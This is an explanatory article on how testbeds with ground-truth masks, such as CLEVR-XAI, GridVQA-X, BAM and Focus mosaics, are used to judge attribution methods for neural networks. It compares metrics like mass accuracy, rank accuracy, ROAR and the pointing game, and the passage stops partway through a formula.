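# What makes evaluation data useful for testing neural network explanations: selectivity, controlled variation and realism

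## What a testbed for explanations is and why one is needed

A neural network uses a very large number of learned weights to turn an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "sheep". Reading the weights does not explain why the photograph got that label. Explainable AI is the research field that tries to explain such predictions. Its most common tool is the attribution method, which gives each input feature (a pixel, a word, a column of a table) a score for its contribution to one prediction. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) write such an explanation as a vector e = (e₁, …, e_D), with one number for each of the D features of the input x. When the features are pixels, the numbers form an image the same size as the original, called a heatmap.

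A testbed is a dataset, a model and a scoring rule used together to test explanation methods. Unlike ordinary data, it includes a ground truth, which is an explanation taken as correct. The scoring rule compares a method's output with this ground truth. For images, the ground truth is usually a mask, the set of pixels that a correct heatmap should highlight.

A single prediction shows why a testbed is needed. *CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2022) uses computer-rendered scenes of balls, cubes and cylinders on a grey floor, and a network that answers questions about them. Asked what the large cyan ball in one scene is made of, the network correctly answered "metal". Among the attribution methods used to compute heatmaps of this answer, Layer-wise Relevance Propagation put 97 percent of the total score on the ball, and Gradient×Input put 7 percent there. We can tell which heatmap to prefer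 because the floor is a uniform grey and carries no information about the ball. With a photograph of sheep on a hillside we usually can't tell, because the hillside may help the network recognise the sheep.

### Why looking at the heatmap is not enough

Most people would expect a heatmap for "sheep" to cover the sheep. If it covers the grass instead, either the attribution method went wrong or it correctly shows that the network recognises sheep by their pasture. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on evaluation metrics, describes four possible cases. A sensible-looking heatmap can come from a sound network and a sound method, or from a flawed network and a flawed method whose errors happen to look right. An odd-looking heatmap means that either the network or the method is flawed, but the viewer can't tell which from the picture. A viewer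 who judges by appearance therefore reaches the correct conclusion in only one of the four cases.

The confusion here is between faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness is how well an explanation agrees with what the model actually uses, and plausibility is how well it agrees with what people expect or annotate. Dembinsky and colleagues stress that the two need not go together, and that a faithful explanation of a network that has learned the wrong thing should look wrong.

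Ideally, a test of explanations would measure their faithfulness, but this is circular because it requires knowing what mattered to the model. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that anyone who already knew this would not need to estimate it.

### What the main attribution methods compute

The methods disagree partly because they compute different things. Gradient, the simplest, scores each pixel by the partial derivative ∂f_c/∂x_i, where f_c is the network's score for class c, so a pixel scores high if a small change to it would move the class score a lot. Gradient×Input multiplies that derivative by the pixel's value. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline image x′ (often plain black) to the image x, and multiplies the average by x_i − x′_i. Its pixel scores add up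 to f_c(x) − f_c(x′), the difference in class score between the image and the baseline.

Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) passes the class score back from the output layer by layer, giving each neuron a share in proportion to its contribution in the forward pass. Guided Backpropagation computes a gradient but drops the negative values at the network's rectifier units, which output zero for any negative input. Grad-CAM stops at the last convolutional layer, which produces a stack of coarse maps, one for each learned pattern. It weights each map by its average gradient, adds the maps, keeps the positive part and enlarges the result to the size of the image.

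LIME and SHAP don't need access to the inside of the network. LIME hides random groups of features, records the network's outputs and fits a linear model to them. The model's coefficients are the feature scores. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory. A feature's score is the average change in output when that feature is added to those already present, taken over all possible orders of adding features. In practice, this average has to be approximated. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues note that on images, LIME and KernelSHAP, a common version of SHAP, treat a whole patch of pixels as one feature.

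### Tests on natural images

Without a ground truth, researchers have relied on substitutes. One is pixel perturbation, also called pixel flipping, which treats the heatmap as a ranking of pixels. The tester blanks out the highest-scoring pixels, a few at a time, and records how fast the network's performance falls. A steep fall counts in favour of the heatmap. The test is easy to run, and it measures the network itself rather than human expectations about which pixels should matter.

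A photograph full of grey holes is an out-of-distribution input, one unlike anything in the training data, so the network's response to it may be unreliable. Hooker and colleagues tested this with ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. On clean images, the network's accuracy was 76.68 percent. When they replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in each image with a constant, accuracy fell to 0.5 percent. When they trained new networks on images damaged in the same way, accuracy was 63.53 percent. The remaining pixels therefore still held enough information to classify most of the images correctly, and most of the original network's drop in accuracy came from how unfamiliar the damaged images were. A steep perturbation curve for a heatmap could have the same cause.

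Their remedy was remove-and-retrain, or ROAR. For a given attribution method, the tester computes a heatmap for every training and test image and replaces the highest-scoring 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of pixels with the mean colour. The tester then trains new networks from scratch on the modified training images and measures their accuracy on the modified test images. If the method is good, accuracy should fall faster than when pixels are chosen at random. Across three datasets, Gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than random.

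That result is damning if the test is sound, but there are reasons to doubt that it is. The scores come from retrained networks, not from the network that the heatmaps explain. Hooker and colleagues concede this but argue that when accuracy drops after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. This holds only to the extent that the original and retrained networks rely on similar features. *GANMEX* (2020), which uses ROAR itself, describes it as more of an indicator of whether a method finds the key features of the dataset. Also, if two regions carry the same information, removing one doesn't lower a retrained network's accuracy, even if the original network relied on that region and not the other.

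*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) found that blurring finished heatmaps before running ROAR usually improved their scores, even though blurring uses only the heatmap and so cannot add information about the network. Scores improved in 76 of 81 comparisons under ROAR and in 78 of 81 under ROAD, a later variant meant to reduce such confounds. Many of the individual differences were small. The likely cause is the shape of the removed regions. On CUB-200, a set of bird photographs, removing half of each image as scattered random pixels left the retrained network at 71 percent accuracy, while removing one random rectangle of the same area left it at 28 percent. Since neither choice of pixels depends on the network, a method can score better under ROAR simply by producing smoother heatmaps.

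Randomization tests check whether heatmaps depend on what the network learned. The tester replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, or trains it on shuffled labels, and sees whether the heatmaps change. An edge detector would fail because its output depends only on the image and so would stay the same. But a procedure can pass without explaining anything. For example, one that used the weights only to seed a random pattern would give a different map for every network. Arras and colleagues accept such tests as an auxiliary sanity check but deny that the tests assess the quality of an explanation for a real prediction.

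Localization tests use an unmodified network and unmodified images, and compare the explanation with human annotations, such as the object boxes and outlines in PASCAL VOC and COCO. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, lists the usual scores. Intersection over union takes a box derived from the heatmap and divides the area it shares with the object's box by the total area the two boxes cover. An energy-based score is the share of the heatmap's total that falls inside the annotated box. The pointing game uses only the highest-scoring pixel, which counts as a hit if it lies on an object of the class in question and as a miss otherwise. Accuracy is the proportion of hits.

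Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, introduced the pointing game and included a baseline that always points at the centre of the image. On PASCAL VOC, this baseline scored 69.5 percent, while LRP scored 68.1 percent on one of the networks they tried. Gradient scored between 76 and 79 percent, at most about ten points above a baseline that ignores the network. On the more crowded COCO images, the centre baseline dropped to 27.7 percent. Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, found that pointing at the centre also did surprisingly well on ImageNet, and made the game harder by requiring a whole highlighted area to fall inside the object's bounding box.

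The choice of localization score can also reverse a ranking. Zhang and colleagues compared two versions of their method on GoogleNet. The contrastive version, which subtracts evidence for other classes, scored higher in the pointing game on PASCAL VOC, with 85.1 percent against 79.3. It did much worse at drawing a box around the main object in ImageNet photographs, with an error rate of 57.0 percent against 38.7, because its maps tend to cover only the most distinctive part of an object. Neither result shows which version explains the network better.

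Even a harder pointing game assumes, like all of these scores, that the network bases its decision on the object. Zhang and colleagues list among their failure cases an image in which the heatmap for a sink lands on the faucet, which they attribute to sinks and faucets often occurring together. But the network may recognise sinks by their faucets, in which case the heatmap is correct and should not be judged against the annotation. *Ablation Path Saliency* (2022) notes that misses are arguably the most informative cases, since they may reveal a classifier that uses the background. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) therefore runs a pointing game together with a perturbation test. The pointing game measures agreement with the annotator and the perturbation test measures relevance to the classifier, so a heatmap that does badly on the first and well on the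 second can expose a network that works in an unexpected way. Localization thus measures plausibility, and it measures faithfulness only if the network relies on the same parts of the image as people do.

### Where "selective, controlled and realistic" comes from

Arras and colleagues compare these tests in a table, with their own testbed in the last row.

| Test | Synthetic | Selective | Same model | Same data |
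|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel perturbation | no | no | yes | no |
| Data randomization | no | no | no | no |
| Model randomization | no | no | no | yes |
| Remove-and-retrain | no | no | no | no |
| Object localization | no | no | yes | yes |
| Pointing game | no | no | yes | yes |
| CLEVR-XAI | yes | yes | yes | yes |

"Same model" and "same data" mean that the evaluation uses the unaltered trained network and unaltered inputs of the kind it was trained on. Perturbation, retraining and randomization each break at least one of these conditions. Localization tests satisfy both but have no control over what natural photographs contain. Arras and colleagues mention classifiers that fail on a cow standing on a beach, or that report a herd of sheep in an empty green landscape. Their rendered scenes all have the same plain background, so a network cannot infer the answer from it.

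The table favors CLEVR-XAI, in the bottom row, partly because of the columns chosen. A "natural images" column would have had a no for CLEVR-XAI and a yes for every other test. Using synthetic data is a way to gain control, but it reduces realism, which the table does not show.

Osman and colleagues (2020) first presented the testbed in *Towards Ground Truth Evaluation of Visual Explanations* as "a restricted and controlled setup", with around 40,000 questions and three attribution methods. The revised version, published in *Information Fusion* in 2022, has about 140,000 questions and ten methods, and is the first to describe the testbed as selective, controlled and realistic.

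Arras and colleagues properly define only "selective". A task is selective if each image contains several objects of potential interest, only some of which are relevant to the prediction, so the model has to pick those out. The meaning of "controlled" has to be inferred from their point that generating both images and questions by program gives more control over biases and artefacts than collecting photographs does. "Realistic" refers mainly to the rendering, in which objects cast shadows, stand in front of one another and appear under varying light. They say they prefer such scenes to a simpler toy task in order to keep the evaluation in a natural visual environment. If realistic means close to practical use in inputs, task, model and test conditions, then good rendering makes the inputs partly realistic, and leaving the network and images unaltered helps make the test conditions realistic.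 Neither settles whether questions about coloured solids resemble anything that people use networks for.

### Two kinds of ground truth

A testbed needs a correct explanation, but "correct" can mean two things. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues distinguish a ground truth about the process that generated the data from a ground truth about the model. The first is the set of features that determine the label, and the second is the set of features that influence the model's prediction, whether or not it has learned the right relationship. In the hillside photograph, the sheep determine the label, but if the network relies on the pasture, a faithful heatmap has to show the pasture.

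It is easy to slide from one to the other. To validate ROAR, Hooker and colleagues generated artificial data with 16 columns by the formula

x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10, with y = 1 if z > 0,

where z, η and ε are random draws and a and d are fixed vectors. Only the first four entries of a differ from zero, so only four columns carry any trace of z, which alone determines the label. They then tested a deliberately upside-down ranking, with the twelve uninformative columns at the top. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed columns in that order, as if the ranking were good. With retraining it held steady until the removal reached the four informative columns. They read this as a success for ROAR, which had exposed a bad ranking.

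The ranking is a bad account of the label. But the noise η runs through all 16 columns, and a least-squares model, the kind they used, can predict better by giving the twelve uninformative columns some weight, because they contain η without z and can be used to subtract noise from the other four. If ε is independent in each column, the weights are proportional to a − d·(a·d)/(|d|² + 0.01), which is generally nonzero in every column. An explanation that gave those twelve columns a score of zero would therefore describe the data correctly but not the model. The quick fall in accuracy without retraining at least partly measured what the model relied on.

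An intervention, a deliberate change to one part of the input, can test the model directly. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues define the true importance of a component S_j, such as a bird's wing, as g_j = f(x) − f(x∖S_j), the change in the model's output when that component is removed. Removing the wing from a natural photograph again leaves a grey hole and an out-of-distribution input. In a synthetic scene, the designer can produce the same bird without the wing and include wingless birds in the training data.

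CLEVR-XAI gets its masks from the data instead. The mask for a simple question covers the object the question is about, and it is a ground truth about the network only to the extent that the network uses that object to answer. This is hard to doubt for a question about colour, since only the object itself shows its colour. For a question about shape, the network might also use the object's shadow on the floor, which the masks leave out, as Arras and colleagues acknowledge.

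## Selectivity: several candidates in the input, only some of them relevant

Matching the mask of a simple CLEVR-XAI question is hard only because the picture contains other objects. If the scene contained only one large ball, any procedure that finds objects would match the mask, even one that never uses the network.

### Why one central object is not enough

A program with no access to the network could outline whatever stands out from the background and give every pixel inside the outline the same score. Its heatmaps would explain nothing about the network, but given a photograph with one sheep in the middle, they would highlight the sheep and score well on a localization test. The baseline that always points at the centre did well on PASCAL VOC for much the same reason.

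To catch such a program, the tester needs an input with at least two candidates and a reason to expect that the network uses one and not the other. Questions about images provide both. Suppose an image contains a small sphere and a large cube, and a network answers "What colour is the small sphere?" and then "What is the large cube made of?" Each question concerns a different object in the same image, so a good attribution method should produce two different heatmaps, while the outlining program produces the same one twice.

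An ordinary image classifier computes the same features from an image whichever class we ask about, and only its last layer combines them differently for each class. Arras and colleagues argue that it would therefore not be surprising if its heatmaps for different classes looked alike. In visual question answering (VQA), by contrast, the question enters the network earlier and changes its intermediate results.

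Their own network, a Relation Network, uses four convolutional layers to turn the image into a coarse grid of feature vectors and a recurrent network to turn the question into a single vector. It then pairs up the grid positions, attaches the question vector to each pair, processes every pair with the same small network and adds up the results. Three final layers output one of 28 possible answers. The convolutional layers never receive the question, so they process the image the same way every time, but everything after them depends on the question.

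### How CLEVR-XAI builds its scenes, questions and masks

CLEVR-XAI reuses the generator of CLEVR, an older dataset for diagnosing how well networks reason about pictures. For each image, the generator first creates a scene graph, which lists every object with its position, attributes and relations to the other objects. Three shapes, two sizes, two materials and eight colours give 96 possible kinds of object. The generator places 3 to 10 objects at random on the floor and renders the scene. Objects often stand close together or partly hide each other. Arras and colleagues consider this an advantage because a network could otherwise recognise a shape from the empty floor around it.

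A second render of each scene, with the lights off and every object in its own flat colour, shows exactly which pixels belong to which object. There are 10,000 such images.

Every question comes with a program, a sequence of basic functions that runs on the scene graph and returns the answer. For "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", the program starts with all the objects, keeps the tiny ones, then the cyan ones, then the spheres, checks that exactly one object is left and returns its material. The answer is correct by construction, and the intermediate steps record which objects the program selected.

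The 39,761 simple questions are all of this kind. They ask for the shape, colour, size or material of one object, and their programs have four to six functions. Arras and colleagues generated four per image and discarded the ill-posed ones. The 100,000 complex questions, ten per image, have the same mix of types as the original CLEVR: 36 percent ask for an attribute, 24 percent ask for a count, 18 percent compare attributes, 13 percent ask whether something exists and 9 percent compare two counts. Their programs have 11 functions on average and as many as 24, and can branch where a question contains "and" or "or".

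The network is trained on the original CLEVR training set, which has 70,000 images and about 700,000 questions. CLEVR-XAI is used only for testing. The network correctly answers 98.2 percent of the simple questions and 93.3 percent of the complex ones.

Simple questions have two masks. *Single Object* covers the object the question is about, and *All Objects* covers every object in the scene. Complex questions have four masks, each containing the one before. An example from Arras and colleagues is "Is there any other thing that has the same size as the shiny sphere?" The program selects the shiny objects, then the spheres among them, and checks that one is left, here a small brown sphere. It then collects the other objects of that size (a grey cube, a purple cylinder and a cyan cube) and returns "yes" because there are some.

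- *Unique* covers every object that the program had to identify as the only one of its kind. Here that is the brown sphere.
- *Unique First-non-empty* adds the last non-empty set of objects that the program produced before the answer. Here that is the three other small objects.
- *Union* covers every object that any step returned, apart from the opening step that returns the whole scene. This brings in a large purple cylinder, because it is shiny and so passed the first filter.
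- *All Objects* covers everything, whatever the question.

### Scoring a heatmap against a mask

Most attribution methods give three scores per pixel, one each for red, green and blue. The tester combines these into one non-negative number R_k for each pixel k, for example by adding their squares. The sum of R_k over all pixels is the heatmap's total relevance, and the evaluation scores measure how much of it falls in the relevant part of the image.

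Let M be the set of pixels in the mask and N the number of pixels in the image. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the relevance that lies inside the mask:

mass accuracy = Σ_{k∈M} R_k / Σ_{k=1}^{N} R_k.

Relevance rank accuracy uses only the order of the pixels. If the mask has K pixels, the tester takes the set T_K of the K highest-scoring pixels in the heatmap and works out what share of them lies in the mask:

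rank accuracy = |T_K ∩ M| / K.

Suppose an image has 100 pixels, of which 10 belong to the target object, 20 to other objects and 70 to the background. A heatmap puts 60 percent of its relevance on the target, 30 percent on the other objects and 10 percent on the background. Its mass accuracy is 0.60 with the narrow mask (the target only) and 0.90 with the wide mask (all objects). A uniform heatmap, which gives every pixel the same relevance, gets 0.10 and 0.30. The wide mask therefore raises the first heatmap's score but lowers it relative to chance, from six times the uniform heatmap's score to three times.

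The outlining program described earlier spreads its relevance evenly over the 30 object pixels, so it scores 10/30 = 0.33 with the narrow mask and 1.00 with the wide one. The wide mask therefore ranks a program that uses no information about the network above the heatmap that favours the target, while the narrow mask ranks it below.

These percentages alone don't determine rank accuracy. If the heatmap spreads relevance evenly within each region, each target pixel gets 6 percent of the total, each pixel of the other objects 1.5 percent and each background pixel about 0.14 percent. The ten highest pixels are then exactly the target, so rank accuracy is 1.00 even though 40 percent of the relevance lies elsewhere. If four target pixels instead hold the target's entire 60 percent, the top ten contain only those four target pixels, and rank accuracy drops to 0.40 while mass accuracy stays at 0.60.

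Arras and colleagues claim that a heatmap doesn't need to fill the object's outline to do well on either score. This is fully true for mass accuracy but only partly true for rank accuracy, because a heatmap that marks a few telling pixels and leaves the rest of the object blank scores lower. A few pixels outside the object with very high relevance can sharply reduce mass accuracy while barely affecting rank accuracy.

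The chance level is much lower for the real images than in the example. The network takes images of 128 × 128 = 16,384 pixels. The target of a simple question has 428 pixels on average, so a uniform heatmap would have a mean mass accuracy of 0.026. The mean would be 0.012 for small targets (189 pixels on average) and 0.041 for large ones (679 pixels). All objects together take up 2,654 pixels on average, so the chance level for the wide mask is 0.16. A random ordering of the pixels has the same expected values for rank accuracy.

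### What the narrow mask reveals

Arras and colleagues scored the same heatmaps with both masks. The difference between the two mass accuracies is the share of relevance on objects the question was not about, and the relevance outside the wide mask is on the background. The table shows this split for seven methods, as mean percentages over the simple questions that the network answered correctly. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the image.

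| Method | Target object | Other objects | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 85 | 11 | 4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 71 | 26 | 3 |
| SmoothGrad | 60 | 13 | 27 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 58 | 14 | 28 |
| Gradient | 49 | 17 | 34 |
| Gradient×Input | 43 | 13 | 44 |
| Grad-CAM | 9 | 23 | 68 |
| Uniform heatmap | 3 | 14 | 84 |

With the wide mask, Integrated Gradients scores 0.97 and LRP 0.96, which is too close to choose between them. With the narrow mask, they score 0.71 and 0.85. Integrated Gradients places about 26% of its relevance on the wrong objects, compared with about 11% for LRP.

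The near-perfect wide score of Integrated Gradients is explained by its baseline. The method's pixel scores contain the factor x_i − x′_i, and the baseline x′ here was a uniform grey, the mean colour of the training images. The floor is also grey, so on most of the background this factor and the pixel scores are close to zero, whatever the network does there. With a black baseline, the method's narrow score was only 0.27. The wide mask mostly tests whether a method gives the floor low scores, which a well-chosen baseline ensures.

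Placing relevance on objects rather than the floor and choosing the right object are separate abilities, and telling which one a method lacks requires both masks. Gradient scores far below Integrated Gradients with either mask. But of the relevance each method places on objects, about 74 percent lies on the target for Gradient and 73 percent for Integrated Gradients. Gradient is therefore no worse at picking the object, and scores lower because a third of its relevance falls on empty floor. The share on the target is 89 percent for LRP, and for the outlining program it would be around 16 percent, the ratio of the average mask sizes.

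Grad-CAM's 9 percent is very low partly because of the method's coarse resolution. According to the layer sizes in the paper's appendix, the network's last convolutional layer, where Grad-CAM stops, has only 7 × 7 positions. Each position covers about 330 pixels of the image, which is more than an average small object covers, so Grad-CAM can't stay within a narrow mask even if it highlights the right object.

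Rank accuracy also separates the two leading methods. LRP scores 0.74 with the wide mask and 0.72 with the narrow one, while Integrated Gradients drops from 0.72 to 0.53. Unlike mass accuracy, rank accuracy doesn't have to fall when the mask shrinks. SmoothGrad rises from 0.34 to 0.49 because only its few hundred highest-ranked pixels count with the narrow mask, and those are better placed than the next two thousand. A comparison of rank accuracies across masks is therefore weak evidence about selectivity unless one also considers how the relevance is distributed.

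Relevance on other objects may not be an error. To identify the tiny cyan sphere, a network has to rule out the other spheres, and it may classify a ball as large partly by comparing it with its neighbours. A faithful heatmap could then put some relevance on those neighbours, and the narrow mask would penalise it. Arras and colleagues leave open whether any method could reach 1.0. They suspect that the network is sometimes uncertain between objects, since scores are higher when it is more confident. Restricting the test to questions about colour, the clearest case, hardly changes the results.

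They also leave out the questions that the network got wrong. Dembinsky and colleagues say that this practice, common in tests with ground truth masks, assumes that a correct prediction means the model used the intended evidence. They repeat others' advice to score only predictions that are both correct and confident. An example from CLEVR-XAI shows why wrong answers are left out. Asked for the colour of a yellow rubber ball, the network answered "brown", and the heatmaps from all the methods assigned no relevance to the ball. Arras and colleagues conclude that the network relied on a small brown cylinder nearby. If so, the heatmaps were accurate even though they scored zero.

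In another case, the network answered that a small purple block was blue. LRP put 37 percent of its relevance on the block, while Gradient put 94 percent there. Arras and colleagues think the network had based its answer on a large blue cube instead. If so, Gradient would get a very high score for a bad explanation.

A correct answer doesn't guarantee that the network used the right object either. There are only two materials, so a network that uses the wrong object will still give the right material about half the time. With an accuracy of 98.2 percent, this can't happen often. Even if every question had two equally likely answers and every error came from using the wrong object, the network would have used the wrong object in about 3.6 percent of cases. On a harder task with lower accuracy, correct answers would be much weaker evidence that the network used the right object.

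### Complex questions have no unique correct mask

When a question is about one object, the relevant object is easy to identify. For complex questions, Arras and colleagues say there is no unique way to define the relevant objects, so they supply several masks. The next table gives the average size of each mask, the resulting score of a uniform heatmap and the mean mass accuracy of four methods. The scores exclude counting questions, which the network answers less reliably, and questions whose answer is "no, there is no such object", since nothing in the scene matches the description.

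| Mask | Mean pixels | Uniform heatmap | LRP | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique | 837 | 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Unique First-non-empty | 1,042 | 0.06 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| Union | 1,958 | 0.12 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| All Objects | 2,650 | 0.16 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.62 |

The order of the methods is broadly stable, and Arras and colleagues take this as evidence that the complex questions are suitable for comparing them, but the gaps between methods vary widely with the mask. LRP leads Integrated Gradients by 15 points with the Unique mask, by 4 points with Union and not at all with All Objects. About a fifth of the relevance from Integrated Gradients lies on objects that some step of the program returned but that the Unique mask leaves out. Whether this is a fault depends on whether the network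 uses those objects. The program can't show that, because the network may work through the question in different steps.

For the question about the shiny sphere, the Unique mask contains only the sphere, but the answer is "yes" only because there are other small objects in the scene. A heatmap that ignored those objects would get a perfect score despite missing part of the reason for the answer. The Union mask has the opposite problem. It includes the large purple cylinder because the program filters by material before shape. If the program filtered by shape first, the answer would be the same, but the mask would exclude the cylinder and include any matt spheres. Whether an explanation of the network is correct can't depend on the order of two interchangeable filters.

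The Unique mask exists for 89,873 of the 100,000 questions. The others have none because their programs never single out one object. For 214 questions, the First-non-empty and Union masks are missing too.

Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues (2026), in *GridVQA-X*, criticise CLEVR-XAI on this point and try to build questions with a unique explanation. Their images are grids of coloured shapes, and a typical question is "How many red squares are left of the blue circle?" The red squares to the left are the targets and the blue circle is an anchor, an object that the question uses to locate the targets. The mask covers the targets and anchors, and everything else is a distractor.

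The distractors are not random. Suppose a question has several anchors, and let V_i be the region of the grid that satisfies the relation to anchor i. For each anchor k, the generator computes

C_k = (⋂_{i≠k} V_i) \ V_k,

the region where an object would satisfy every relation except the one to anchor k. Unless this region is empty, the generator puts at least one object there that looks just like a target. A network that ignores anchor k will therefore count too many objects.

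Such near misses make the task more strictly selective than random shapes do. Belsare and colleagues also trained a network on scenes without them, where no red square stood outside the right region. That network could count all the red squares, and did so perfectly, but its accuracy was 49 percent on scenes with near misses. In the scenes without near misses, the blue circle is part of the question but the network does not need it, so a mask that includes it would be wrong.

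Changing a distractor can change the answer if it turns the distractor into a target. If the question asks how many red squares are to the left of the blue circle, moving one there from the right raises the count by one. Their argument for uniqueness, that only targets and anchors matter because changing a distractor can't change the answer, therefore holds only for changes that leave the distractor a distractor, and a network can identify an object as a distractor only by examining it. Uniqueness also fails when a question asks whether there is any red square on the left and the scene has two, because either one is a sufficient explanation. GridVQA-X reduces the ambiguity about the correct explanation, mainly through its near misses, but does not remove it.

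The near misses expose a failure that a less selective test would hide. Belsare and colleagues tested MultiSHAP, a method based on Shapley values that scores combinations of words and image regions. It outlined objects well, with an intersection over union above 0.5, but it was a poor explanation of a network that uses the spatial relation, because it highlighted everything that matched the target's colour and shape, including objects on the wrong side of the anchor.

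Another method, DIME, spread its relevance widely. Its mass accuracy rose in crowded grids, while its intersection over union stayed at about 0.20. Crowded grids contain more targets and so have larger masks, which capture more of a diffuse heatmap by chance. Mass accuracies for masks of different sizes are hard to compare unless the chance level is also reported.

### Selecting by label: BAM

Like changing the question, training two networks on the same images with different labels changes what is relevant without changing the image. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, did this with a testbed called BAM. They cut objects such as dogs and backpacks out of COCO photographs, scaled them to between a third and a half of the image, and pasted them at random places into photographs of scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. BAM has ten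 kinds of object and ten kinds of scene, with 1,000 images for each of the 100 pairings. Every object appears equally often in every scene, so neither helps predict the other.

One network learned to name the object and the other to name the scene. Yang and Kim checked that the two rely on different parts of the image. When they removed the objects, the object network's accuracy fell from 91.1 to 9.7 percent, about the level of guessing, while the scene network's rose from 94.0 to 95.5 percent. When they replaced the scenery with grey, the scene network's accuracy dropped to 9.8 percent and the object network's stayed above 90 percent.

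A pasted dog should therefore matter much more to the object network than to the scene network. To measure whether an attribution method reflects this, Yang and Kim rescale each heatmap to run from 0 to 1 and take the average score of the pixels in the object. They average this over correctly classified images to get G(f) for a network f. The model contrast score is the difference

MCS = G(f_object) − G(f_scene).

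An outlining program scores zero because it draws the same heatmap for both networks. Grad-CAM scored highest among the pixel-based methods, and only TCAV, which rates a concept such as "dog" as a whole, did better. In a related comparison, Guided Backpropagation's heatmaps changed very little and still showed the dog's edges for networks to which the dog was unimportant.

In that comparison, Yang and Kim trained ten scene networks, with dogs appearing in one scene class for the first network, two for the second, and so on up to all ten. A dog is more useful for identifying the scene when it appears in fewer classes. They describe its importance as generally declining over the series, but their accuracies look more like a step. Removing the dog from the bamboo forest images lowered accuracy by 14 to 21 points for networks trained with dogs in up to six classes, and by at most 2 points for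 those trained with dogs in seven or more. A method can therefore correlate well with the series by capturing only this one large change.

BAM compares methods by differences, so it does not require specifying how important the dog is in absolute terms, but it loses information. A method that scores the dog at 0.9 for the object network and 0.6 for the scene network has the same contrast as one that scores it at 0.3 and 0, although the first would lead users of the scene network to think the dog matters a good deal. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues similarly object that the test compares models and does not measure the quality of an explanation on its own.

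Two further scores in BAM need only one network. One is the input dependence rate, the share of images in which an explanation of the scene network gives the pasted object a lower score than the scenery it covers. Choosing regions at random gives a rate of about 50 percent. Grad-CAM and Gradient did best.

For the input independence rate, Yang and Kim adjust the pixels of a dog picture until adding it to a scene barely changes the network's output, though the dog is still plainly visible. In one example the output changed by 0.2, when its total size was 31.9. The score is the share of images in which the attribution to that region changes by less than 10 percent. Most methods except Grad-CAM and Gradient failed in over 80 percent of the images. Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients multiply by the pixel values, so a conspicuous dog can show up in the heatmap just because it is in the picture.

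### Selecting by class: mosaics and grids

BAM needs specially trained networks. Mosaics, by contrast, work with ordinary classifiers and need no outlines of objects. Arias-Duart, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues (2021), in *Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases*, put four photographs in a two-by-two grid, two from a target class and two from other classes, in random positions. The attribution method has to explain the network's score for the target class c. If R_c is the sum of the positive relevance in a region, the Focus score of a mosaic m is

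F(m) = (R_c(img₁) + R_c(img₂)) / R_c(m),

where img₁ and img₂ are the two photographs of the target class. This is mass accuracy with half of the image as the mask, so a uniform heatmap gets 0.5.

The mask is deliberately coarse. In a mosaic of sheep and cats, relevance on the pasture around the sheep counts as correct, so the test does not assume that the network must use the animal itself. The photographs are intact and only the seams between them look unlike the training data, but a network trained on single photographs has never processed four at once.

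Focus depends on the network being explained. Grad-CAM averaged 0.94 for a network trained to tell dogs from cats and 0.49 for the same architecture with random weights. Its averages ranged from 0.79 to 0.97 across three architectures and four datasets. LRP scored close to Grad-CAM on accurate networks but lower on most of the weaker ones. SmoothGrad stayed between 0.50 and 0.58, and Integrated Gradients between 0.50 and 0.69.

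Grad-CAM succeeds here but fails on CLEVR-XAI, where the task is much harder. Here it only has to find the right half of a large image, for which a coarse map is good enough, while on CLEVR-XAI it has to find an object that fills 2.6 percent of a small one. Integrated Gradients did poorly here with a black baseline, which also hurt its results on CLEVR-XAI.

Focus also discards negative relevance. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) treats Focus as a precision, tp/(tp + fp), where positive relevance on the target class counts as a true positive and positive relevance elsewhere as a false positive. It adds scores that count negative relevance on the other classes as a true negative, so a method gets credit for marking the cats in a mosaic as evidence against "dog". These added scores are only suitable for methods that produce negative values.

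The Focus score relies on the assumption that evidence for a class is more common in photographs of that class, which can fail in a single mosaic. In one mosaic of peacocks and iguanas, Grad-CAM's Focus for "peacock" was only 0.49, because much of the relevance fell on a round scale on an iguana's jowl that resembles the eye-spots on a peacock's feathers. Arias-Duart and colleagues interpret this as a bias of the network that Grad-CAM correctly revealed, and they propose searching for low scores to find such biases. That is a sensible use of the score, but it means that a low Focus can indicate either a bad method or a good method applied to a biased network. Averaging over thousands of mosaics helps, since all the methods explain the same networks. When one method averages 0.88 and another 0.58 on the same network, evidence shared between classes can't alone explain the lower score.

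Grid-based localization is a stricter relative of the same test. It uses an n × n grid in which each class appears at most once, and scores the share of positive relevance that falls in the one correct cell. As *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) gives the formula, the score for cell i is

L_i = Σ_{p∈x_i} A⁺(p) / Σ_{j=1}^{n²} Σ_{p∈x_j} A⁺(p),

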